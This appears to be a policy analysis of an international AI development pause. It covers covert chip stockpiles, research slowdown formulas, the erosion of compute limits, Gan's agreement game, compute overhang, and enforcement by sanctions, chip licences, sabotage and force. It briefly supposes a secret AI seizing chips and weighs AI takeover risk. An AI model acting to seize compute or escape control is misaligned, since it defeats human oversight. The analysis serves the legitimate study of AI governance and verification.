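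The median estimate of how many chips could be hidden is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, with an interval of roughly 200,000 to 2.8 million. In the scenario *AI 2040*, the world has about 200 million at the start of 2029, so the median would be about 0.75 per cent of the total. The covert Chinese project in the scenario's storyline has only about 500,000, or 0.25 per cent.

The 1.5 million figure is an estimate of how many chips China could divert, without accounting for the chance that later searches or informants expose the project, whereas the 500,000 figure is an assumption about the project's size in one storyline. A cautious government might well choose a smaller project than it could manage, because every extra site and engineer adds to the risk of exposure. The forecasters disagreed about covert projects while writing the scenario, and they still consider their uncertainty substantial.

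Epoch AI's figure for smuggled chips, 660,000, lies between the two figures for how many China would hide, and neither is far below it. The smuggled chips were a larger share of the world's compute only because the world had about 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, a ninth of the stock projected in the scenario by 2029. If the stock grew more slowly, or an agreement came sooner, the same number of hidden chips would be a larger share.

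### From chips to progress

Half a million chips would be more than enough to train a forbidden model. An H100 performs about 10^15 calculations a second, the speed used earlier to explain MIRI's thresholds. If one fast network linked all the chips, they would reach MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about half an hour and 10^27 FLOP, the limit in some looser proposals, in about 23 days. A single hidden site with 10,000 chips would need 28 hours to reach the lower limit and about three years to reach the higher one.

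But moving the frontier takes more than one training run, since a lab must also run experiments and, increasingly, AI systems that do the research. A simple formula gives a rough idea of how much a shortage of chips would slow this work:

slowdown = (chips in open research ÷ hidden chips)^α

The exponent α measures how strongly the pace of research depends on compute. If α is 0.5, as in Gan's model, the pace grows with the square root of compute, so a lab needs four times as many chips to do research twice as fast.

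In *AI 2040*, about 100 million of the world's 200 million H100-equivalents are used for AI research before the agreement. A covert project with 500,000 would have 1/200 as many. If research speed scales with the square root of the number of chips, the project would take about 14 years to make the progress that open research would make in one. With 1.5 million chips, or 1/67 as many, it would take about eight years.

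The AI Futures Project thinks that compute matters more than the square-root rule implies. Its best guess is that a tenfold cut in compute would make an intelligence explosion (a period in which AI rapidly speeds up its own improvement) six times slower, with an 80 per cent interval from 3.5 to eight. A critique discussed below, Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, attributes a figure of about five to the group. The table gives the time a secret project would need to match one year of open progress:

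| Slowdown from a tenfold cut in compute | α | With 500,000 hidden chips | With 1.5 million hidden chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.30 | 5 years | 3.5 years |
| 3.2 times (square root) | 0.50 | 14 years | 8 years |
| 3.5 times | 0.54 | 18 years | 10 years |
| 5 times | 0.70 | 41 years | 19 years |
| 6 times | 0.78 | 62 years | 26 years |
| 8 times | 0.90 | 120 years | 44 years |

The square-root rule is more favorable to the cheat than any value in the AI Futures Project's interval. The top row is more favorable still, and would be closer to the truth if progress depended mainly on good ideas that researchers could test with little compute. The results differ so much because a small change in α has a large effect when one side has 200 times as many chips. The longest times are not very reliable, since they extrapolate from an estimate about a tenfold difference to a much larger one.

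The group's fuller model gives a result similar to that of the square-root rule. Astral Codex Ten reports that a project with 1.5 per cent of the world's compute, the share that the chip census might miss, would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. One reader of *AI 2040* inferred that the scenario's covert project would reach superintelligence around 2044, about 14 years after the pause begins.

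A project with 500,000 H100-equivalents would have nearly as much compute as xAI had in 2025, so it would not be slow by that year's standards. It would be 14 times slower than the labs of 2029 because, in the scenario, open research is extremely fast by then.

### What the example leaves out

The calculation treats all the world's research chips as one project. But competing companies keep secrets and repeat one another's experiments, while a single government project could avoid most of that waste. In the extreme case, if ten equal labs all did the same work, the covert project would in effect compete with 10 million chips instead of 100 million. By the square-root rule, a project with 500,000 chips would then need about four and a half years to match a year of open progress, and one with 1.5 million would need about two and a half. Labs do learn from each other, so the true figures should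 be higher, but the original estimate of 14 years for 500,000 chips is probably too long for a well-run project.

The expected growth in the number of chips matters just as much. If half the world's compute at the end of 2025 had been doing AI research, it would have been only 22 times the compute of 500,000 hidden chips, and the hidden chips could have matched a year of its progress in less than five years. A government would have found it harder to hide that many chips then, because the world had fewer of them, but the long delays in *AI 2040* still depend partly on the world building chips rapidly for several more years.

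Other omitted factors would put the cheat at a disadvantage. A commenter on *AI 2040* estimates that most AI chips break after about five years of use. At a fourteenth of the open pace, five years of secret work would produce about as much progress as four months of open work, or about seven months with 1.5 million chips. Saving some chips for later would slow the project down, and making replacements in secret would make it easier to find. Spreading the chips over many small sites would also slow training, and the project could not recruit openly.

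A slow project also has to stay hidden for longer. If the other parties had a 10 per cent chance of exposing it each year, it would have a 43 per cent chance of lasting eight years and a 23 per cent chance of lasting 14. Adding chips would shorten the work but probably raise the yearly risk. If tripling the project from 500,000 to 1.5 million chips doubled that risk to 20 per cent, its chance of lasting the eight years it would then need would be 17 per cent, so the smaller project would be safer.

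### Help from published methods

Forethought, a research group, objects that because Plan A would make research public, a cheat could immediately adopt every method that the governments had banned as too dangerous. If those methods made each chip ten times as productive, the covert project's disadvantage would fall from 200-fold to 20-fold, and by the square-root rule its 14 years would become about four and a half. If the open labs also wasted nine tenths of their compute on duplicate work, the project would need only about 17 months.

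The AI Futures Project replies that chips, unlike methods, cannot leak. Its plan therefore aims to get most legal progress from adding chips, and would steer researchers towards methods that work only on a very large scale. One commenter on *AI 2040* thinks that about 90 per cent of past algorithmic progress depended on scale. If so, a small project could not use most of the methods it read about. Forethought suggests that legal projects could also design their software and chips together, so that the software would run very inefficiently on anyone else's hardware.

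These measures would limit what a covert project could copy, but they would not stop it from discovering forbidden methods on its own. They also might not stop all dangerous publications. A member of the AI Futures Project concedes that researchers probably cannot learn to make AI safe without also finding some better methods.

Another reader objected that 1.5 million H100-equivalents perform between 1.5 and 6 million petaFLOP (a petaFLOP is 10^15 calculations) every second. One rough estimate puts the human brain at one petaFLOP per second, so if somebody found a method as efficient as the brain, the hidden chips could run more than a million human-level minds. The reply was again that chips do not leak, and that the plan adds legal chips for this reason. The added chips keep the covert project's share small, but a small share might still be enough. The slowdown formula is useful only if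 frontier research still takes enormous amounts of compute.

### A short distance to the goal

Readers of *AI 2040* also asked why a covert project would need more than ten years to do work that labs working openly would have finished in about one. They added that China was unlikely to sign a pause that left it a year behind, so its legal labs would first catch up with the American frontier. A Chinese covert project would then start from the most advanced models the agreement allowed.

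The AI Futures Project answered that the last year of an open race would use a vast amount of compute, and a covert project would have to do the same work with a tiny fraction of it. The formula supports this answer, but it also implies that the time a covert project needs is proportional to the work left when the pause begins. If the pause began three months before the goal instead of a year, a project with 500,000 chips would need three and a half years and one with 1.5 million would need two. Governments cannot know in advance how close the goal is. An agreement that looked safe because hidden projects were 14 times slower could end up giving only a few years of protection.

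### A frontier that stands still

Matching a year of open progress matters only if that year leads to a decisive capability. Taking the lead could be much easier, because if everyone else has stopped, a covert project that starts at the frontier moves ahead with its first improvement, however slowly it works.

A hidden project would find it harder to overtake legal research that was still advancing. Under the square-root rule, a project with 500,000 chips advances at about 7 per cent of the pace of unrestricted development, and one with 1.5 million at about 12 per cent. A regime could therefore slow legal AI development by 80 per cent, to 20 per cent of the unrestricted pace, and still keep it ahead of either project. This assumes that the square-root rule holds and that the hidden project gains nothing from banned methods.

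The AI Futures Project accepts that a full halt is more vulnerable to a covert project than Plan A is. In the discussion of *AI 2040*, one of its members said that a covert project with 100,000 chips would gain little strategic advantage under Plan A, but that after a long halt the same project might be only a few years from automating AI research by 2040. A critic who would rather dismantle the chip industry doubted this. The critic put the chance that spies would find the project above 70 per cent, and said its chips would wear out without replacements. Even if the project built a superintelligence, the critic argued, there would be no large data centres or advanced robots for it to use, so it would have to build factories, which other countries could see and bomb.

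Under Plan A, by contrast, a secret AI could try to seize some of the legal stock of chips. Three per cent of 100 million chips would be 3 million, six times as many as the covert project in the scenario has. Plan A therefore makes a covert project less likely to get ahead, but one that did could capture more chips. The AI Futures Project member did not think either approach was obviously safer.

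A hidden project could also catch up during Plan A's own pause in the mid-2030s, when the frontier would stop advancing. The group answers that by 2040 governments would be very confident that no covert project existed, thanks to lie detectors and ways of auditing AI that protect secrets. It adds that they would very likely find a project of that size even without these tools. But the group also lists speeding up both technologies as further work, so the first part of its answer depends on inventions that may not arrive in time.

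### Whether the project is worth attempting

In the scenario, the AI Futures Project gives a covert project less than a 10 per cent chance of victory, because it would have to both stay hidden and advance fast enough. The group concludes that the attempt would not be worth making. One reader disagreed, arguing that slowing America could be a goal in itself, so China would gain from signing the agreement and cheating even if its project failed.

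The reader's argument explains why China might sign, but it explains less well why China would cheat. Signing alone would slow the United States, and a covert project would put that benefit at risk. The argument is stronger if the only penalty for getting caught were the end of the agreement. China would then return to the race having already slowed its rival for several years, so even a small chance of victory might seem worth the risk.

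## How long the protection lasts

An agreement that deters cheating in its first year may no longer do so by its fifth. Better methods let a covert project do more with the same chips, factories keep making chips that a country could divert to forbidden research, and AI systems speed up that research.

### How fast better methods erode a limit

Estimates of how quickly algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed for a given capability differ widely. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds a reduction of about 1.6-fold a year for models of a fixed size trained on fixed data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two- to sixfold a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80 per cent interval from two to 50, and *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* estimates about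 20-fold, with an interval from two to 200.

These rates imply very different lifetimes for a training limit. The table shows how soon a model that takes 10^27 FLOP today, the limit in some of the looser proposals, would fit under MIRI's limit of 10^24:

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Years until the model fits under MIRI's limit |
|---|---|
| 1.6-fold (Gundlach) | 15 |
| 2-fold (low end of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*) | 10 |
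| 6-fold (high end of the same range) | 4 |
| 10-fold (Epoch AI) | 3 |
| 20-fold (*Catch up algorithmic progress*) | 2.3 |

The estimates differ partly because the higher ones include gains from better training data, which Gundlach's leaves out. Some gains also depend on the size of the training run. The transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than the LSTM, an older design, in small runs of 10^15 FLOP, and 26 times less in runs 30 times larger. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88 per cent of the gains it studied (on a logarithmic scale) to changes whose benefit depends on the size of the run, although Epoch AI points out that the paper extrapolates from experiments about 100,000 times smaller than the largest runs it covers.

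Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that past algorithmic gains would have looked much smaller if training runs had not kept growing. If that is right, a cap on training also slows the algorithmic progress that erodes the cap. Better data is harder to contain, because a small project can collect it from strong models already in use. In an early demonstration of distillation, DistilBERT kept 97 per cent of a larger model's capabilities with 3 per cent of the larger model's training compute. A regime that left today's models running would let cheats use the same method to train capable models with less compute.

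In *The Closing Window*, a MIRI paper, Barnett (2026) concludes that governments would probably have to restrict some research to restrain AI for more than a few months. Barnett classes algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, whereas a government can repair a failure of chip monitoring. If one consumer graphics card could ever train a catastrophically dangerous model, limits on compute would probably stop working.

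### AI that speeds up AI research

The best evidence on how much AI speeds up its own development comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It spent about 11 weeks in 2026 examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. According to passages quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times. On Anthropic's own index of benchmarks, the speed-up is 1.9 times, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

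Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes about 80 per cent of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI, though with much uncertainty. The index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check. Progress in the comparison period may also have been unusually slow. In informal polls, employees guessed that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, but METR considered this very weak evidence. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, separately estimated the effect from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. On standard economic assumptions, Kwa finds that coding agents alone more than doubled researchers' output, though some colleagues disagree.

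METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, so progress from methods and data must have more than doubled in speed. If compute had previously contributed as much as methods and data, and its contribution stayed the same while total progress doubled in speed, methods and data would have to advance three times as fast. A threefold yearly fall in the compute needed for a given capability would then become a 27-fold fall (3 × 3 × 3).

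A covert project could not expect the same benefit. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, while a hidden project would have to divide a small stock of chips between running its AI researchers and running their experiments. But automation would weaken the research limits meant to slow such a project. Inspectors can interview a few thousand human specialists, but Barnett expects restrictions aimed at people to work far less well once AI systems can do the research.

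### Gan's agreement clock

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan shows how growing compute could end an agreement even if both countries had kept it until then. In the scenario, both countries have halted AI development, the follower is six months behind the leader, and each must choose whether to keep the pause or secretly advance.

Gan values survival at 1 for each country and strategic control at another 4, which the countries would split equally after a race. The chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one advances and 40 per cent if both do. Developing AI costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. Mutual restraint is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2, or 2.5, to each country. The same method gives the other payoffs, with the leader's first:

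| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| Leader advances | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

Without monitoring, this is a prisoner's dilemma. With monitoring, a country that catches its rival in time can resume development, which leaves both with the race payoff of 1.0. The threat to resume is credible because the country would get only 0.6 by waiting. By the earlier deterrence formula, a country complies if its chance of being caught in time is at least (3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1.0), or 32 per cent.

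"In time" means before the follower reaches the frozen frontier. A secret advance that begins at the start of the pause would take 12 months to get there, so monitors need to detect cheating at a rate of about 3.2 per cent a month to have a 32 per cent chance of catching it. But each country's compute doubles every six months during the pause, so an advance that begins later has more compute and reaches the frontier sooner. Monitors then need a higher monthly detection rate to have the same chance of catching it.

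Faster monitoring costs more. Gan sets the price to each country at 0.27 for every percentage point of monthly detection. Cooperation is worth 1.5 more than racing, so neither country will pay more than that:

| Months into the pause | Months a secret advance needs to catch up | Detection rate needed per month | Cost of monitoring | Gain from cooperating after that cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 3.2% | 0.86 | 0.64 |
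| 6 | 10.3 | 3.7% | 1.01 | 0.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 4.4% | 1.20 | 0.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 5.4% | 1.46 | 0.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 6.7% | 1.80 | −0.30 |

The burden of inspections reaches 1.5 at month 18.9, when the response window has shrunk to 6.9 months. Inspectors could still deter cheating after that, but both countries would rather race than accept that burden. The follower would still be as far behind as on the first day, so a government that watched only the visible gap would see no warning.

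An inspection standard can go out of date in the same way. Suppose the parties promise to detect any secret advance within a year. A follower that starts cheating at month 12 needs only 8.6 months, so inspectors who found the project after ten months would meet the standard but still be too late.

### What moves the deadline

Gan's dates change a great deal with the inputs:

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation is worth its cost |
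|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research, and inspectors verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never worth it |
| A country needs two months to resume development | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The leader's secret advances also get faster as compute grows | 12.4 |
| Diffusion supplies 41% of the follower's initial progress, not 81% | 2.5 |
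| The follower has as much compute as the leader and copies nothing | Never worth it |

Matched safety research helps by making cooperation safer. In Gan's model, it cuts the chance of catastrophe under mutual restraint from 10 to 6.8 per cent, which makes cheating less tempting and leaves more to spend on monitoring. With cheap monitoring, the model's range ends at month 31.8, because after that the planned 36-month pause would end before a cheat could catch up.

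The values of survival and control are not based on evidence, and Gan says that the dates do not estimate how long a treaty would last. The dates also depend heavily on the risk of catastrophe. Gan's simulation of a full-speed race ends in catastrophe 80 per cent of the time. At that risk, a country that caught its rival racing would at first rather keep waiting than race too, so its threat to race would not be credible, and cooperation would work only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. At a risk of 28 per cent, cooperation is worth so little that the agreement ends almost immediately at the baseline price of monitoring.

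Two other assumptions probably make the estimated response window too short for a well-enforced regime. One is that a cheat's compute keeps doubling. If inspectors control every new chip, a hidden stockpile cannot grow, and only better methods and leaks can shorten the window. Gan's assumption fits a state that has defeated the monitoring at its declared data centres, where chips accumulate.

The other is that overtaking the frozen frontier is decisive. In Gan's own simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day passes the halted leader, but the leader reaches the top of the capability scale first, 3.6 months after resuming on schedule at month 36. Once ahead, the follower can rely only on its own research, which is much slower. The objection holds in this case only if the follower gains something lasting from its temporary lead before the pause ends.

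### A pause of years or of decades

The AI Futures Project wants to delay superintelligence by a decade, from 2030 to 2040. Gan dates the scenario's full halt from 2035 to 2040, roughly three times as long as the game's baseline agreement. But the protection would erode more slowly under Plan A, because its planners expect the world's stock of compute to grow by between 26 and 100 per cent a year from 2034, whereas Gan assumes it quadruples every year.

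The case for this timetable is that it gives safety researchers time to work while the agreement holds. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the plan lets the pause continue indefinitely if researchers have not learned to control superintelligence by 2040. The group has also sketched Plan S, a slowdown of more than 25 years, which Kokotajlo says might be even better. A contributor to the scenario favours a variant that would tightly restrict the supply of chips and let methods improve slowly, and thinks this could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases.

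MIRI wants a halt that could last decades. Barnett argues for stopping before anyone trains a dangerous model, partly from fear of extinction and partly because, once such a model exists, a regime must also watch small clusters. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running one takes only a few. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, and no government could prove to a rival that it had deleted every copy.

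Barnett counts models that can substantially speed up AI research as dangerous in this sense. Under Plan A, the pause would begin only after AI had matched the best human experts, well past that point. METR's findings suggest that the best models of 2026 may already be close to speeding up AI research substantially, so a long halt that began now might also require controls on who runs existing models.

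A halt lasting decades depends almost entirely on its limits on research. If methods improved threefold a year, the compute needed for a given model would fall about 3.5 billion-fold in 20 years. Even at Gundlach's rate of 1.6-fold a year, it would fall about 12,000-fold. If restrictions held the yearly improvement to 10 per cent, the compute needed would fall less than sevenfold.

Supporters of a long halt also disagree about how to use the time. One reader of *AI 2040* wanted to wait until people had greatly increased human intelligence and then leave the decision to wiser successors. Kokotajlo replied that enhancing the whole population would almost certainly take at least 30 years, and that a few enhanced people might build superintelligence faster.

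### If the agreement collapses

An older argument against pausing AI is that chips would accumulate while developers weren't allowed to use them fully. This "compute overhang" would let developers make up some of the lost time when the pause ended. In Gan's model, compute grows 64-fold during a 36-month pause, which makes research eight times as fast. The leader then makes progress in 3.6 months that would have taken 18 months without a pause. The three-year pause therefore delays the most advanced AI by less than two years. Developers also pass through the most dangerous stage much more quickly, although they start it with three more years of safety research.

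The overhang depends on somebody buying the chips. A ban on large training runs would remove one reason to buy them, but companies would still want chips to serve customers. The hardwired pause proposed in October 2026 would largely avoid the overhang, since its new chips could run approved models but not train others.

Plan A would add chips deliberately. Forethought's Tom Davidson calls the result "dry tinder", because a fire that the agreement had held back would spread much faster if the agreement failed. Davidson calculates that compute would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. If each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion five times faster, a collapse in 2033 would start one that ran 25 times as fast, and a collapse in 2040 one that ran about 600 times as fast. The result changes with the value of compute, but even the square-root rule gives alarming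 speeds:

| Speed-up from ten times as much compute | A year's progress after a collapse in 2033 | A year's progress after a collapse in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2 times (square root) | 5 weeks | 4 days |
| 5 times (Davidson, citing the AI Futures Project) | 2 weeks | 14 hours |

The shortest times are hard to believe. A commenter on Forethought's post objected that some steps take a fixed time however many chips a developer has. If an experiment takes a week to produce a result, nobody can learn from it sooner. If such waiting made up a tenth of a year's work, the work could never take less than about five weeks. Even that would leave other countries very little time to respond.

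If the agreement collapsed, more competitors would also be close to the frontier. During the 2030s more companies and countries would acquire enough chips for a fast intelligence explosion, and everyone would know the methods, including the banned ones. Each would have a reason to start first in case another did. By Davidson's account, the United States would enter the agreement with 80 per cent of the world's compute and China with 8 per cent. By 2040 the United States would have 35 per cent, China 20 per cent and the rest of the world 45 per cent. The American advantage over China would shrink from ten to one to less than two to one without anyone cheating.

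For a reader who regards Beijing as the worst actor, this is a stronger version of the objection than the one about hidden chips. Davidson thinks a decisive Chinese lead would probably end in a global dictatorship, but still judges that Plan A reduces the risk of an AI takeover much more than it raises the risk of Chinese dominance. That judgement depends on how dangerous an unrestrained race would be. If a race is 99 per cent likely to end in extinction, a faster intelligence explosion after the plan collapses can hardly make things worse. But if the risk is 10 per cent because limited compute prevents an explosion, building up chips could create the danger the plan is meant to prevent.

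The AI Futures Project's main proposal is to threaten to destroy the data centres of any country that breaks the deal. Davidson would start by freezing the supply of chips and letting methods improve slowly. Governments could add chips later if this proved unsafe, but would find it very hard to scrap expensive data centres and factories. However, gains from more chips are probably safer than gains from new methods, because a large model can reason in readable text while a more efficient one may reason in a form people cannot read. New methods can also leak to covert projects.

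### Whether to publish the research

Plan A would make public almost everything an AI researcher can see, including training code and experimental results, but would keep model weights and customers' data secret. Planned Obsolescence, a blog whose author works at METR, supports the idea with METR's experience. When METR prepared a report on the risk of losing control of AI, it had to justify each question to the companies in advance and could not simply ask them to describe their training. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and for months only a few people at METR could discuss them. If the research were public, outsiders could notice dangers that nobody had thought to ask about, and rival companies' researchers could point out violations as they happened.

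But publication would also help followers. The blog accepts that it would destroy very valuable intellectual property and give up a large part of the American lead. Anthropic faced the same choice when it censored METR's assessment, removing most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish's explanation that the details could give others a roadmap for going faster. Readers must therefore take METR's conclusions largely on trust. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* shows the harm secrecy can do, since METR found that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration.

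People who want to restrict research argue that AI has advanced largely because researchers shared their discoveries. One reader of *AI 2040* cites Google's publication of the transformer, which OpenAI and Anthropic later built on, and considers slower progress the main benefit of secrecy. Kokotajlo answers that limits on what researchers may say would make it harder for the public to judge whether an AI system is safe. He is open to stricter rules if governments can reduce that harm.

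How much a cheat would learn from published work depends on whether the methods work at small scale. In the comments on *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a defender of the plan argues that sudden breakthroughs needing far less than frontier compute have been rare. The evidence that most gains depend on scale supports this, but it covers the design and training of basic language models and barely covers better data or reinforcement learning. A project that already has half a million chips could also use many methods that would be useless to a small group.

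Publishing research works well in a regime where legal developers keep advancing and have far more chips than any cheat, because they can use most new methods better than a covert project can. Under a full halt, only the cheat would use a published improvement, so MIRI has good reason to restrict such work. Even Plan A needs a way to forbid dangerous methods, and *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* supports open research but criticizes the plan for not specifying how the governments would decide what to ban. Planned Obsolescence expects governments to settle for less than full openness and let outside auditors see the research on the public's behalf. That would give cheats less to copy, but the public would have to trust the auditors, as it now has to trust METR.

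## Stopping cheats and states that refuse to join

Finding a secret AI project protects people only if other governments can stop it before it becomes decisive. In Gan's example, a follower that starts cheating about 19 months into a pause passes the frozen frontier in just under seven months. Other governments have that long to notice the cheating, agree on what they have seen and act.

How hard it is to stop a state that cheats or refuses to join depends on the state. A small state that never joined probably buys its chips abroad and cannot defend its data centres against a great power. The United States and China are much harder to stop, because each designs its own chips, has nuclear weapons and would help to run the agreement.

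### Complaints and sanctions

Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, a country that suspects another of cheating first notifies it. The suspected country then has 36 hours to acknowledge the message and five days to explain itself. If the explanation is unconvincing, the agreement's Executive Council can call a challenge inspection, and the host must open the site within 24 hours. The process takes about a week at best.

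Such a complaint can clear up an honest mistake. It can also stop a company that has hidden chips from its own government, because the government can send the police. A government that ordered the cheating will deny it, and can use the five days to empty the site. Other countries may search vehicles leaving the site, but only after the Council has called the inspection.

The Council's first members would be the United States and China, and a challenge inspection needs consensus, so either could block an inspection on its own territory. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, MIRI's earlier public draft from the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, lets a majority of a 15-member council decide. That rule would be better at exposing cheating by great powers, which also gives them a reason to reject it.

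*What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) lists heavier penalties, starting with closer inspection and moving on to economic sanctions, visa bans and asset freezes, with the destruction of AI infrastructure as a last resort. Governments can announce sanctions in a day, but the damage builds up over months or years, too slowly to stop a project that needs seven months. Sanctions are more useful as a threat made in advance, because a leader who expects them has more to lose from being caught. They work less well against a large economy, which can hurt the countries that impose them. The draft suggests appealing to the UN Security Council before using force, but the United States and China can each veto the Council's resolutions.

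### Cutting off chips and cloud access

A state that rents all its compute from a cloud company can lose it the same day the company decides to close its account. MIRI's earlier draft would allow only members to own or operate AI chips that could contribute to superintelligence. Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips to non-members, and would need permission to sell them even other advanced processors.

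A holdout that already owns chips can run them until they wear out. With 10,000 H100s, it could soon exceed MIRI's training limit, but advancing the frontier of AI research would take far longer. It would need 33 years, by the square-root rule, to match one year of research on half the world's 2025 chip stock. Better methods would shorten that time, but a coalition that withheld new chips from a weak holdout would probably have years to try other measures.

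Governments could act faster if chips needed permission to run. *Part III* of a series on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes AI chips with an added security processor that can report what a chip has done or restrict what it may do. One version would stop working without a signed licence from a government. Officials could refuse licences to chips that had gone missing, making them useless to anyone who could not defeat the processor. Chips already in use without such processors would be unaffected.

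Cutting off supplies would hurt China too, since it still depends heavily on American chips, but a covert project there would already have its hardware. Leaving the agreement openly would be harder, at least on paper. MIRI's draft requires a year's notice, during which the departing state must give up or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. Scher and colleagues say this goes beyond the withdrawal terms they could readily find in past treaties. A great power that wanted to leave so it could race would be unlikely to give up that hardware first.

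### Why most states would probably join

Scher and colleagues expect a coalition led by the United States and China to bring in nearly every other country. It could offer them security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and impose sanctions on states that still refused. Members could also keep running their own chips under inspection.

The argument is convincing for most countries. The two leaders have about nine tenths of the world's AI compute, so a typical third country would give up a race it had little chance of winning. In return, it would keep its access to existing AI and gain some protection from what the leaders might otherwise build.

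It is less convincing for a state like Russia, which has nuclear weapons but no advanced chip industry. The coalition could hardly threaten to invade Russia, but it could deny Russia chips if China and the United States both enforced the ban. If relations between the two worsened, each might protect its own friends, and a holdout could then get chips from whichever of them was willing to sell.

### Threatening sabotage

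In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that great powers can deter one another without a treaty. Rivals have a reason to sabotage any state's attempt to build a superintelligence, because that state could use it to dominate them or could lose control of it, which could destroy them. If every government expects sabotage, none makes an open bid for dominance. The paper calls this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

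*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), from MIRI, describes possible attacks, from hacking and corrupting a rival's model to destroying data centres or the chip supply chain. A cyberattack prepared in advance could take effect within hours, even against a great power. But the victim could usually repair the damage, so sabotage is more likely to delay a project than to end it.

One criticism is that nobody knows what should trigger an attack. A missile launch is unmistakable, but AI improves gradually and mostly out of sight. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) points out that the strategy assumes there is a level of progress that rivals can detect and interrupt in time. If they set the level too low, they will attack data centres that threaten nobody, and if they set it too high, they may act after the dangerous system exists. A treaty helps because a limit such as 10^24 FLOP is much clearer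 than an "aggressive bid" for dominance.

Deterrence also depends on what leaders believe. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that states will slow down peacefully only if the main decision-makers already accept the logic of MAIM, and that there is always someone who has not heard it. Wildeford is also sceptical in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, and with two colleagues doubts that states would have the foresight to consider aggressive measures against a racing rival. Hendrycks and Khoja reply in AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that intelligence agencies and cyber forces need little excuse to spy on a rival's AI projects and prepare attacks, because that is their job. This is a good reason to expect that the means of sabotage will exist, but it gives less reason to expect a president to order an attack within a few months on disputed evidence.

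A saboteur must also be able to find and reach the target. The threat of attack gives every state a reason to bury or scatter its data centres, and this would make them harder to inspect too. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* notes that the superpowers once limited missile defences that might have undermined nuclear deterrence, and governments could similarly agree not to harden their data centres. A RAND paper, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), instead proposes deterring conflict by making the AI ecosystem more resilient. If both great powers succeeded, neither could rely on sabotage to stop the other from cheating.

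The third worry is that threatening sabotage could lead to war. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND assessment of the proposal, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) object that such threats are "unilateral and coercive", as quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja. The reply in AI Frontiers is that this objection mistakes self-defence for aggression, since a rival can regard the pursuit of dominance through superintelligence as an act of war. But if each government sees its own attack as self-defence, each will feel entitled to retaliate against the other's. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, would rely instead on mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. *Against racing to AGI* treats escalation as a real drawback of deterrence, but notes that an unrestrained race also raises that risk.

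A milder version would let each side switch off the other's chips. Scher and colleagues suggest that American and Chinese officials could install switches in each other's declared clusters that would shut the clusters down permanently. Aarne and Petrie propose a similar veto through chip licences and call it a "less explosive" relative of MAIM. The switches would not work at a hidden site, but a country that hid a tenth of its chips would risk losing the other nine tenths. A hacker or a panicking government could also use the switches when nobody had cheated.

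### Military force

Article XII of MIRI's draft allows "Protective Actions". A member with credible evidence that any state is building superintelligence in breach of the limits, or is about to, may hack the project, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. It must try milder measures first, except in an emergency. It must also publish a statement naming its targets and the conditions under which it will stop, and it may not use the attack to take territory or change a government. The other members promise not to treat a measured attack as aggression, and the Council reviews it afterwards. The article applies equally to members, holdouts and states that have withdrawn.

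Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang would leave each state to make its own threats, whereas MIRI wants states to consent to the threat when they sign the agreement. Scher and colleagues state the threat explicitly because they think potential cheats will then take it more seriously.

The threat of force is believable against a weak holdout. Aircraft could destroy a known data centre within hours of an order, and the holdout could not easily replace the chips if the coalition controlled the supply. However, copies of the model's weights and the knowledge of how to train another model might survive.

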